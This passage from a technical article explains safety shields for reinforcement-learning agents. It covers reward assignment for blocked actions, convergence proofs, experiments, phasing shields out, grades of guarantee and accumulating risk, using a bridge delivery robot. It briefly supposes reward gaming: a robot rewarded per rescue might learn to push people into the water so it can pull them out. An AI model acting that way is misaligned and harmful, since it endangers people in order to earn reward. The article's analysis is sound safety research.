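| Before the update | 0.961 | 0.951 | 0.941 |
| Punish the proposal | 0.456 | 0.951 | 0.941 |
| Give the proposal the executed action's reward | 0.956 | 0.951 | 0.941 |
| Credit only the executed action | 0.961 | 0.951 | 0.941 |

Punishment works fastest. "Down" is no longer the robot's first choice, so the robot proposes "idle" itself. Each wait then lowers the value of "idle" by half a percent, and after three waits "left" has the highest value. Once the robot has learned the detour, "left" is worth 0.923, "idle" 0.914 and "down" 0.914 − 1 = −0.086.

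The size of the punishment hardly matters in the long run. A rejected proposal ends up with the value of the action that replaces it, minus the punishment, so even a punishment of 0.01 ranks it below the replacement. Without a shield, a penalty has to outweigh whatever the robot gains by pushing, but a shielded robot gains nothing by proposing a push, because the proposal never gets it across the bridge.

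If the proposed action receives the executed action's reward, the value of "down" falls slowly until it equals that of "idle", 0.914. The robot still learns the detour. But when waiting is the best permitted choice, for instance because the person is about to step off the bridge, "down" and "idle" tie for the highest value. The robot may then propose the push, which is harmless only while the shield is in place.

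Crediting only the executed action changes nothing in this example. The robot never updates the value of "down", and "idle" stays at 0.951 because its update uses that outdated value. A partial remedy is to take the maximum only over the next state's permitted actions, as *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes for masked Q-learning. The value of "idle" then falls to 0.946 and keeps falling, but "down" is still the robot's first choice. The robot therefore stays stuck if it sends only one proposal, but eventually goes left if it sends a complete list.

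A robot that starts with all its Q-values at 0 and always trains with the shield on avoids this trap, because "down" keeps its initial value of 0 wherever the shield forbids it. A robot that uses a neural network is less protected, because the network may generalize a high value for "down" from states where the bridge is empty to states where the bridge is occupied, and no update corrects the value there.

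None of the three options makes it safe to remove the shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* warns that even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid forbidden actions. The robot learns to avoid a push only in states where it has proposed one, or in states that its network treats as similar.

Researchers haven't settled on one training rule for cases where the shield changes the agent's action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists the rule used by each of 13 general-purpose methods that replace or project actions. Six penalize the proposed action, five give it the reward earned by the executed action, and two assign that reward to the executed action.

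The learning algorithm also limits the choice of which action to credit. Q-learning can learn from any action, including one chosen by the shield. On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn from actions chosen by their current policy, so crediting the executed action may train them on an action that their policy hardly ever chooses.

### Several updates from one list

A preference list gives the agent more to learn from. If the shield rejects all k entries and executes a fallback action, the agent can make k + 1 updates in a single step, one for each rejected entry and one for the fallback.

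Suppose the robot is on the bridge between two people, and all its Q-values are 0. It sends the shield the list (down, up), and the shield rejects both actions and executes "idle". With a punishment of −1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the Q-values of "down" and "up" both fall to −0.5, while that of "idle" stays at 0. Without the shield, the robot would have had to push both people to make the same two updates.

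Without punishment, the extra updates contain less information. If the shield rejects "down" and executes "left", the values of both actions move towards the same target. The robot learns only that the shield makes proposing "down" lead to the same result as proposing "left". A forbidden proposal can therefore end up with the same value as the best permitted action in any state, not just in states where waiting is best.

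### Why the fallback rule must stay fixed

Q-learning on an ordinary MDP converges to the correct Q-values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* extends this result to shielded agents by treating the shield as part of the environment. For a post-shield that takes one proposal, the new MDP has the transition probabilities

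P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, σ_post(s, a))

and the reward changes in the same way. The agent's actions in this MDP are its proposals, and proposing "down" has the effect of idling. A fixed punishment only changes the reward. If the shield picks its fallback at random, P′ averages over the possible fallbacks.

The proof doesn't apply if the fallback action changes over time, because P′ then changes too and there is no single set of Q-values to converge to. This can happen under a rule that designers might well choose: replacing a forbidden proposal with the permitted action that has the highest Q-value. In the bridge example, this action is "idle" at first and "left" after the robot has learned the detour, so "down" is worth 0.914 at first and 0.923 later. Learning may still succeed under such a rule, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

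With preference lists, each complete list counts as one action in the new MDP, so a robot that ranks three of its six basic actions has 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 actions to choose from. The proof doesn't quite cover an agent that stores only six Q-values, one for each basic action, because the result of ranking "down" first depends on which action is ranked second.

Crediting only the executed action makes each update a correct Q-learning update for an MDP that contains only the permitted actions, provided the maximum runs over those actions. It doesn't matter how the shield chose the action or whether its rule has changed, as long as the robot executes every permitted action often enough. The values of forbidden actions remain arbitrary, so the agent needs a complete list or a mask to benefit.

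The proof also assumes that the agent observes any information the shield stores. In the water tank described earlier, the shield tracks how long ago the valve last moved. An agent that saw only the water level couldn't tell why the same proposal sometimes worked and sometimes didn't.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* likewise says that learning can converge only if corrections do not change over time, but it also recommends adjusting a probabilistic shield's threshold as the agent improves. The requirement and the recommendation are compatible only if the adjustments eventually stop. The agent can then converge from whatever Q-values it has.

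### The experiments of 2017

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* tested shields in four domains. In most of them, the shielded agents learned faster than the unshielded ones:

| Task | Learning algorithm | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds | Q-learning with a table | No violations and generally faster learning |
| Car | Deep Q-network | No crashes and faster learning |
| *Seaquest* | Deep Q-network | No violations and about the same score |
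| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA | The same optimal policy, reached much sooner |

SARSA is a variant of Q-learning that updates with the next action the agent actually takes instead of the best one.

In the smaller, nine-by-nine grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. An unshielded robot with a large penalty for violations never reached the maximum reward. A post-shielded robot that proposed a list of three actions and was punished for rejected proposals did reach it, and learned faster than the unshielded robots.

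The car had to drive clockwise around a block. It moved three pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees, so it had to start turning well before it reached a wall. Its shield's only input was which walls were less than 60 pixels away. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Each crash sent it back to the start, which helps explain why the shielded car learned faster.

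Of these experiments, only the 15-by-9 grid bears directly on how to assign the reward. The robot sent a list of one or three actions, with or without punishment for rejected ones. Only the robot with three actions and no punishment found the optimal path. After a rejection, the robot updated two Q-values if its list had one action and up to four if it had three.

Punishment made the result worse, which is surprising because it applies only to forbidden proposals and so in theory leaves the best permitted path unchanged. The difference must come from how the robot learned in the limited time available, but Alshiekh and colleagues don't explain it. They also don't report how much the results varied between training runs, so this experiment is weak evidence against punishment in general.

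### Testing the advice to credit the executed action

Eight years later, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommended tying the reward to the action the shield chose, arguing that a post-shield can otherwise disrupt the link between an action and its reward. Results from the 15-by-9 grid can't confirm this advice, because every shielded robot there also updated its rejected proposals. The article's drone demonstrations can't confirm it either, because they used pre-shields.

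*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Krasowski, Thumm and their co-authors, tested three ways of enforcing safety: replacing a forbidden action with a random permitted one, projecting it onto the nearest permitted one, and masking. The researchers trained agents to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a simulated four-rotor drone that moved in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms, counting the discrete and continuous versions of PPO separately, and ran each configuration with ten random seeds.

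All three methods prevented every violation, while the unshielded agents still committed some after their learning had levelled off. On the quadrotor task, replacement earned the highest average reward and projection and masking earned less. How the agents assigned the reward also made a difference:

| Training rule | With replacement | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Give the proposal the executed action's reward | Good | Much worse than with replacement |
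| The same, plus a punishment | Best | Best |
| Credit only the executed action | Worse than the first rule | Better than the first rule |
| Credit the executed action and punish the proposal | Worse than the first rule | Better than the first rule |

For replacement, the article's advice made learning worse and punishment helped, contrary to the result on the 15-by-9 grid. One possible reason is that two of the five algorithms were versions of PPO, which isn't designed to learn from actions its policy didn't choose. Averaging over all five could hide a benefit for Q-learning. A designer who uses PPO with a post-shield should probably start with a punishment, but the evidence for Q-learning is less clear.

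The poor result for masking is weak evidence about the bridge robot with its six actions. For continuous actions, the experiment used a new and rather restrictive method that shrinks the whole range of actions to fit inside the permitted set while keeping the same centre. Suppose the robot can choose any southward speed from −1 to 1, and the shield permits everything up to 0.2. The method then maps the full range onto −0.2 to 0.2. A proposed speed of 0.5 becomes 0.1, and the robot can no longer retreat at full speed (−1), although the shield would allow it.

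Comparisons on other tasks give no consistent ranking. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brosowsky and colleagues found that agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection in a driving task. Wang found that a car with masking reached the goal less often, but it had only three actions to choose from. Ceusters and colleagues found that, in an energy system, replacement with a fixed failsafe controller did better than replacement with random permitted actions.

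### Why projection can slow learning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a weakness of projection called action aliasing. Many forbidden proposals share the same nearest permitted action, so they all earn the same reward, however close they were to being permitted.

In the earlier example with continuous speeds, the shield permits a southward speed of at most 0.2. It projects the proposals (0.3, 1.0) and (0.3, 0.3) onto the same action, (0.3, 0.2). The second proposal is much closer to the limit than the first, but the robot can't learn this from the reward.

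Treating the shield as part of the policy instead of the environment doesn't remove the problem. The learning algorithm then calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action. If the robot lowers its proposed southward speed from 1.0 to 0.9, the executed speed is still 0.2. The calculated effect is 0, which gives the algorithm no signal to lower the proposal.

A punishment proportional to the distance between the proposed and executed actions restores the missing information. With a weight of 0.5, the robot loses 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the first proposal and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the second. It can then improve step by step until its proposals are permitted. This may partly explain why punishment helped so much with projection in the quadrotor experiment.

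### Adding a shield to a finished policy

An engineer can avoid the question of credit by training the policy without a shield and adding one afterwards, but the policy then cannot adapt to the shield.

In the bridge example, a robot that has stopped learning still ranks "idle" above the detour, as it did without the shield. It doesn't push anyone, but it waits in front of the person until the episode ends.

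A designer cannot predict this failure from the policy's performance without the shield. The failure also depends on the environment, since a robot that meets only people who soon move on would just be late. The designer should therefore test the policy and the shield together and, if possible, continue training with the shield in place.

### Removing the shield

The opposite case is a policy that trained with a shield and then has to act without one. Könighofer and colleagues studied this in a two-player version of the video game *Snake*. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. The shield blocks moves with too high a risk of collision.

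Their main idea was the informed shield. Whenever the agent enters a state where the shield blocks some actions, it receives a reward of −100 for each blocked action, even if it hasn't proposed that action. An ordinary punishment applies only to actions the agent proposes.

They trained one agent to concentrate on apples and another to take risks by cutting off its opponent, each for 270,000 steps. All the shielded versions earned more reward during training than the unshielded ones. The final policies of the risk-taking agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one, which blocked any move with a risk above 0.01:

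| Training | Reward without shield | Wins without shield | Reward with shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.13 | 870 | 95.97 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield | 39.06 | 698 | 93.26 | 906 |
| Informed shield, risk limit 0.01 | 60.28 | 776 | 97.50 | 919 |
| Informed shield, risk limit 0.5 | 45.05 | 741 | 96.89 | 925 |

The agent trained without a shield won most often when all the agents were tested without one. The agent trained with the strict informed shield made up a little less than half of the difference between 698 and 870 wins. When tested with the shield, the four policies performed almost equally, and chance could explain the remaining differences. Information about blocked actions is therefore useful, but it does not replace the shield.

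Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the punishment comes too early for the agent to learn about the danger. The shield blocks a move that might lead to a collision several steps later, so the agent never experiences the collision or practices escaping from dangerous positions. Once the shield is removed, one risky move puts the agent in a situation that its training never included.

The problem isn't limited to post-shields, since the shield in *Snake* was a pre-shield. The strategy-game agents failed in a similar way when they lost their action masks after training. In each case, the shield had made it unnecessary for the agent to learn something.

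### Phasing the shield out

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, had more success removing a shield. Partial observability means the agent sees only part of the state. A delivery robot in fog, for instance, might not know whether anyone is on the bridge. Their shield tracks every state the agent could be in, given its observations so far, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them.

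To calculate this shield, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The shield also keeps the agent out of states from which it could no longer reach its goal.

They tested it in six grid worlds, with tasks such as crossing a maze of invisible traps or escaping from a faster robot. In two of the settings, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. Then they either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. When the shield didn't apply, the agent could take forbidden actions and receive the negative reward. These are the average numbers of episodes with a violation:

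| Setting | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

Even when the shield was switched off suddenly, the agent committed about half as many violations as one that had never had a shield. In *Snake*, the shield had the opposite effect. The most likely reason for the difference is that rewards were rare in the six grid worlds. In the escape task, an agent moving at random reached the exit about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. In the maze, a random agent without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one survived and reached the exit after about 47. The shield therefore helped the agent find successful routes, which it could still follow after the shield was removed. The *Snake* agent collected apples often enough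 to learn without this help.

Switching the shield off gradually worked far better because the agent experienced the consequences of forbidden actions a few at a time, when it already had a good policy. The number of violations during training (27) was low partly because the shield was still protecting the agent, but the 5 violations afterwards indicate that the agent had learned most of what the shield had enforced.

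Carr and colleagues recommend phasing out shields that are too cautious, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical to safety. The rule against pushing people is critical to safety. If its shield applies with probability 0.9, one in ten proposed pushes goes through, so a designer could phase it out only in a simulator. If the robot still pushed someone in a few episodes afterwards, it would need its shield back before it was used on a real bridge.

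## What each placement can guarantee

A shield protects people only while it is in place, and even then its guarantee is conditional. For the rule against pushing, the robot never pushes anyone into the water if

1. the shield receives the correct facts about the current state,
2. its model or risk estimator is right about what each action can lead to,
3. the formal constraint expresses what the designer meant,
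4. there is always a permitted action, and
5. every action passes through the shield before it reaches the environment.

None of the five conditions concerns the quality of the agent's policy, so the guarantee is the same for a well-trained robot and an untrained one. This is why *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* describes it as largely independent of the learning algorithm. But the guarantee depends on all five conditions holding. A designer who is 99% sure of each can be only 95% sure of all five together, because in the worst case the 1% chances of error add up.

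### How each condition can fail

A shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision", but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that it can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If a robot's camera misses one person in 1,000, even a flawless shield will let the robot walk into that person. Dargasz's simulator supplies the relevant facts directly, so the bridge experiments don't test the effect of such errors. A designer can include sensor failures in the model and give them a probability, but the guarantee is then no longer absolute. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests this approach because assuming that sensors never fail is too optimistic and assuming that they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful.

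The guarantee requires a model that includes every event that actually happens, though it may also include events that never do. Suppose people in the model move at most one tile per step, and there are two empty bridge tiles between the robot and a person. The shield permits "down", but someone running two tiles per step reaches the same tile in the same step. Adding runners to the model restores the guarantee but makes the robot wait more often. People in the bridge simulation follow fixed paths, and Dargasz acknowledges that real people are much less predictable.

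The constraint can be narrower than its purpose. The simulation counts a push only if the robot moves onto a person's bridge tile and that person ends up in the water, so it wouldn't count a fall by someone who jumped aside to avoid the robot. The agent can also set the constraint aside. It had done so in favour of a rescue when it made the 44 pushes in the first thousand test episodes, so those pushes were not failures of the shield.

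If no safe action exists, a shield formally cannot be computed, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends lowering the safety requirements where possible. A robot that starts in the winning region, from which it can always stay safe, never runs out of safe actions as long as the model is right. But the robot may start outside that region, or a moral dilemma may leave no action that satisfies every obligation. A fallback can then limit the damage, but without any guarantee.

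Finally, some actions may bypass the shield, as the rescue policy's actions do in Dargasz's design. This is acceptable only if the policy pushes people when, and only when, a rescue requires it, which depends on its reward. Dargasz rewards the policy for emptying the water, and warns that a reward for each person rescued would probably teach it to push people in so that it could pull them out again. Once one person was in the water and a policy trained that way had control, the agent would treat further pushes as part of the rescue, and the shield would not stop them.

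### The same permitted set gives the same guarantee

With the same permitted set, and a permitted fallback behind the post-shield, both placements ensure that

executed action ∈ σ_pre(s)

The same sequences of events can occur with either shield placement, since a post-shielded agent might happen to propose only permitted actions. The guarantee covers every sequence that the permitted actions allow, so it can't depend on the shield's placement. This is true of limits on risk as well as absolute prohibitions.

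The number of accidents can still differ between pre-shielding and post-shielding. On the first tile of the icy bridge, with a risk threshold of 0.05, the shield permits both "up", at a risk of 0.01, and "idle", at 0.019. If the robot chooses "down" and a post-shield replaces that with "idle", it runs almost twice the risk of a pre-shielded robot that chooses "up".

### Where the placements differ

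A pre-shield works only if the agent applies the mask. If a programmer forgets to pass the mask along after training, nothing stops the robot from choosing an action that harms the person on the bridge. A post-shield checks each action after the agent chooses it and before the robot carries it out, so a bug in the agent can't get a forbidden action past it.

However, a post-shield can execute actions that the agent never chose, so the shield itself will cause a push if its fallback is unsafe, such as "up" when someone is behind the robot. The designer can prevent this by testing the fallback like any other action and keeping "idle" as a last resort. If the preference list includes every action, the post-shield needs a fallback only when it permits none of them, and a pre-shield needs one in that case too.

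Timing also matters outside the simulator, because people keep walking while the robot computes. Suppose the policy takes 300 milliseconds to choose an action. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 42 centimetres in that time, so a pre-shield's result may be out of date before the robot acts on it. If a post-shield reads the positions again after the policy has chosen and takes 50 milliseconds to check the action, the person moves only 7 centimetres between that reading and the end of the check. But the check is the last step before the action, so the designer must also plan for it not finishing in time. In that case, the robot should execute a fallback that needs no further check instead of the unchecked proposal.

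Delayed observations affect both placements. If the shield's information is one step old, the first bridge tile may look empty when someone has just stepped onto it. The shield must then block "down" whenever a person could have reached that tile in the meantime. Cano Córdoba extended deterministic shields to handle such delays and tested them in a driving simulator.

If a policy can't be retrained and outputs only a single action, only a post-shield will work. If it provides Q-values or probabilities, an engineer can mask those instead. Both methods give the same guarantee, but either may prevent a robot from completing its task. Dargasz trained a robot without a shield in a world where a person permanently blocked one of two bridges. With the shield switched on, the robot could no longer reach its goal from part of the northern shore, because its learned route led over the blocked bridge.

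A designer can also use both placements, as GRACE does by restricting the agent's options first and checking the chosen action afterwards. If both shields use the same permitted set, the post-shield catches errors in how the agent applies the mask but not errors in the set itself. If the shields use different estimators, each can catch some of the other's mistakes. For example, if each misses 2% of pushes and their errors are independent, only 0.04% of pushes get past both. If each also blocks 5% of harmless actions, together they block almost 10%. The gain in safety is smaller if both rely on the same camera, because their errors are then less independent.

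Two shields can also leave the robot with no permitted action, even if each shield on its own always permits at least one. One might permit only "idle" and "up" while the other permits only "left". To guarantee that the robot always has an action, the designer has to compute one permitted set from all the rules together.

Dargasz is right that neither placement has an intrinsic advantage for the reason-based agent in the bridge simulation. There, the delivery network scores all six actions, the environment doesn't change while the agent chooses, and "idle" never pushes anyone. On a real bridge, a post-shield could check the final action against fresh observations, which is a good reason to have one, possibly in addition to a pre-shield.

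### Five grades of guarantee

Since the placement doesn't determine the strength of the guarantee, the method of judging actions must. The shields discussed so far fall into five grades, with the strongest first:

| Grade | What the designer can promise | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | No violation ever occurs | Shields computed from a game against the environment |
| Bounded probability | At most a share p of runs contains a violation | The risk allowance of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues |
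| Bounded probability, per action | Each action's risk over the next h steps is at most θ | Shields with an absolute threshold |
| In expectation | The average discounted cost stays within a budget, plus an error term | ProSh |
| Empirical only | Tests found few or no violations | The bridge-guarding network and other estimators without an error bound |

Every guarantee in the table assumes that the five conditions hold, with the exceptions that the shield itself allows for. The absolute grade is a special case of the next grade. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that if the agent must be safe with probability 1, their shield is almost the same as the 2017 shield. They add that the relative threshold used by Jansen and colleagues gives the resulting policy no formal guarantee and can violate safety in practice.

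A guarantee in expectation limits only the average across runs. An average of 0.1 pushes per run could mean one push in one run out of ten, or ten pushes in one run out of a hundred. ProSh's guarantee also discounts later pushes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a push at step 500 counts as only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007 of a push, so the guarantee offers little protection to people the robot meets late in a run.

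Empirical evidence can be strong without amounting to a guarantee. In Dargasz's 1,000 test episodes, the robot never pushed anyone except when it prioritised a rescue. But if the shield failed in 0.3% of episodes, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no failure in 1,000:

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

With 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%. A fleet making 1,000 deliveries a day could still push about three people a day. This estimate applies only to conditions like those in the test.

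Some shields combine parts with different grades of guarantee. The normative supervisor's logic is exact about the next action, but the supervisor doesn't look ahead, so only tests can show how often Pac-Man will eat a ghost over a whole game. Dargasz's agent derives its obligations by logic but uses a learned network to decide which actions fulfil them, so its guarantee against pushing is only empirical. The Gaussian-process shield has a proven lower bound on the probability of staying safe, but it can't rely on that bound early in training.

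### How permitted risk adds up

Limiting the risk of each action does not guarantee the same limit over the whole run. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a small MDP in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action A and a risky action B. The designer wants the probability of reaching a bad state within four steps to be at most 0.1. Any policy that takes B at most once meets this limit.

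Suppose B fails with probability 0.1. The shield permits B at the first step, because the agent can still meet the requirement by choosing A from then on. If the gamble succeeds, the agent is safe, the shield does the same calculation again, and it permits B again. An agent that gambles at all four steps reaches a bad state with probability

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

which is more than three times the intended limit. The shield applied its rule correctly each time, but the rule doesn't take earlier gambles into account.

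The article considers two alternatives. The first is a shield that blocks B once the agent has taken it, but such shields are hard to compute, and they restrict the agent because of risks it has already survived. The second is a shield that always blocks B. This works in the example, but in general it can leave the agent with no available action even though safe policies exist. The article therefore accepts the rule based only on future risk, along with its weakness.

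With an absolute threshold θ, the risk of a run of T steps is at most T × θ, provided that the shield looks ahead to the end of the run and executes the safest action when nothing meets the threshold. With θ = 0.05, this bound reaches 100% after 20 steps and says nothing about longer runs. Learned shields have the same problem even if their errors are rare. If a robot pushes someone with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of the other steps, the probability of at least one push in 1,000 steps is

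1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep this probability at 1%, the designer would need a risk of about 0.00001 per step, which is hard to verify by testing.

The risk allowance described earlier solves the problem by making the agent pay for each gamble. In the example, the agent starts with an allowance of 0.1. If it takes B, it needs an allowance of 1 for the bad state, which it reaches with probability 0.1. What remains for the good state, q, must satisfy

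0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q ≤ 0.1

so q is 0, and the agent can take only safe actions from then on. It could also spread the risk by taking B with probability 0.26 at each of the four steps, which again gives a total of about 10%.

The remedy requires known safety dynamics and extra training, and it has two other drawbacks. First, it protects people unequally. A robot that has used up its allowance must be more careful around the next person than it was around the last one, although both have the same claim not to be pushed into the water. Second, the limit applies only to a single run. If every delivery starts with a new allowance of 1%, the probability of at least one push in 100 deliveries can again reach 63%.

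ProSh instead uses a budget to limit average cost, and its estimator may be wrong. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore start the agent with less than the full budget. If the error term is 0.05 and the average cost may not exceed 0.1, the agent must start with 0.05, which leaves it less freedom to earn reward.

### Harmless but stuck

A robot can satisfy the guarantee and still achieve nothing. A shield excludes only runs that contain a forbidden action, so it allows a run in which the robot idles forever and never delivers its package or helps anyone. Blocking "idle" wouldn't solve this, because the robot could walk back and forth along the shore instead. To rule out every way of wasting time, the shield would have to block all actions that don't lead to the goal, and it would then determine the route itself.

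This is why blocking alone can't guarantee a liveness property, such as a duty to eventually pull people out when they are in no danger of drowning. A shield can keep the rescue possible, but guaranteeing that it happens needs a further assumption. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions random exploration as one such assumption. Suppose the robot stands next to someone in the water, prefers to idle, and explores with ε = 0.1. It picks "pull out" at random about once in 60 steps, so it will almost certainly rescue the person eventually. But designers usually switch exploration off after training, and the robot may then idle forever.

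A deadline turns the duty into a safety property, which a shield can enforce. If a rescue takes five steps and the designer allows 50, the shield can leave the robot free for 45 steps and then permit only the moves that complete the rescue. Its model must contain the route and allow for delays. If a person may block the only bridge for any length of time, the shield can't guarantee any deadline while enforcing an absolute rule against pushing. The article describes an approach by Avni and colleagues for deciding when to step in, which assigns one penalty to violating a property and another to interfering with the agent so that the shield can weigh the two.

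Dargasz's agent leaves the rescue to a separate policy, so the shield and the rescue policy each need their own evidence that they work. When people fell in at a new spot, the rescue policy failed in most cases, and no shield against pushing could have prevented those failures.

Shielded agents can also block each other. If two delivery robots meet on a narrow bridge and each has a shield that forbids pushing the other, both may wait forever without breaking a rule. Dargasz expects that robots sharing an environment will have to coordinate, for instance by leaving a rescue to the one that can reach the swimmer without pushing anybody. Researchers have built shields for groups of agents, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that most verification problems are undecidable when control is distributed, meaning no algorithm can solve them in every case.
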